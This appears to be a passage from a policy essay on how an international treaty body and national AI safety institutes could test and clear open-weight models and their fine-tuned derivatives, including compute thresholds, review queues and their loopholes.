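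Testers using the same software can still get different results. In November 2024, the institutes' international network held its first joint exercise, in which American, British and Singaporean testers examined Llama 3.1 405B. They measured its general knowledge, its performance in several languages, and how often it made up answers about a text it had been given. Small differences in testing method affected the scores, as did techniques for making a large model run more efficiently. The network's later exercises covered more languages and tested AI agents, including agents attempting cyberattacks.

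The first exercise was a fairly easy case because the model was already public, the tests were not secret, and nobody's product depended on the outcome. If scores varied even then, a treaty would have to specify the exact files, the instructions and tools the model receives, the number of attempts, and the computing budget for each attempt, as well as the questions. Otherwise, an institute with a small budget might clear a model that a richer one would refuse.

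Tests outside the network show how much results can depend on the choice of tasks. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the leading American models, while Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The difference may be partly because CAISI assessed one model and Epoch AI averaged over several, but CAISI's private tests also widened the gap it found for DeepSeek. Estimates of the gap in cyber ability are closer, at six to seven months from Epoch AI and four to seven from AISI. Testers may therefore agree more easily about one well-defined ability than about a model as a whole, which is another reason for separate verdicts.

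Under a 1981 decision of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a member country must accept chemical safety data from another member's laboratory if the laboratory followed the agreed test guidelines and standards of good practice. Government inspectors check the laboratories. Each country still decides for itself whether to allow the chemical.

An international review body could divide the work in a similar way, leaving the measurements to national institutes and deciding itself whether to clear the model. That would limit the damage if an institute favoured its own country's companies. The body could also have a second institute repeat one review in ten, without telling the first institute which reviews would be repeated. With 60 models a year, this would take 36 team-weeks, slightly less than a year's work for one extra team. China was not a founding member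 of the network, so its institutes have no record of joint exercises with the others.

The institutes should share one waiting list. If ten teams worked from a shared list, models would wait about a week on average for a review to start. If two institutes had five teams each and reviewed only their own country's models, the average wait would rise to almost three weeks, because one institute's teams could be idle while models queued at the other. But a shared list would sometimes send an American model to Chinese testers, or the reverse, and governments might prefer the longer wait to that.

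### Derivatives

Even with these savings, reviewers could not check every derivative. People upload about 195 Qwen derivatives a day, or some 71,000 a year. Even a one-day check of each would keep more than 300 teams busy. Most derivatives would be harmless, and someone who modified a model to help build a weapon would not submit it for review. They would not need to upload it either, so a search of public websites would miss the derivatives that matter most.

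The review of the original model therefore has to cover what other people could make from it. Lambert and Brand's figures suggest this would use testers' time efficiently, because most derivatives come from a few model families. In February 2026, 69 per cent of new derivatives were based on Qwen. If testers carefully fine-tuned each new Qwen model in biology and cyberattack, they would learn something about tens of thousands of later versions.

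If reviewers had fine-tuned the model with 10^22 FLOP, the treaty could let the clearance cover any later modification that used less. Anyone who used more would have to submit the new version before publishing it. This threshold fits MIRI's draft well, since the draft would require approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP anyway. A hospital could adapt a cleared model to its own records without asking anyone, but a company that spent a month retraining the model for chemistry would have to return to the reviewers.

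However, small modifications can add up. Ten groups could each improve the previous group's version with 9 × 10^21 FLOP, for a total of 9 × 10^22, without any group crossing the threshold. The treaty could count all the compute used since the last review, but that would require a record of each model's ancestry. On Hugging Face, the uploader supplies that information and can leave it out. People can also average the weights of two models that share a parent, which takes almost no compute and sometimes combines their skills. A hundred derivatives can form 4,950 pairs, far too many to test.

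Compute also does not measure the value of the data. A group with unpublished laboratory results might teach a model more about viruses with 10^20 FLOP than the reviewers did with 10^22 FLOP and public papers. Reviewers could reduce this risk by fine-tuning with the best data that governments would lend them, including secret data. But they would then have to refuse some models that the public could not have made dangerous, without being able to fully explain why.

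After a release, the body could still run automated tests each month on a few hundred of the most popular derivatives, along with any that their makers advertised for biology or hacking. If one proved dangerous, governments could ask Hugging Face and cloud companies to remove it, and the body could test other models from the same parent. But popularity is a poor guide to danger, because an attacker needs only one copy.
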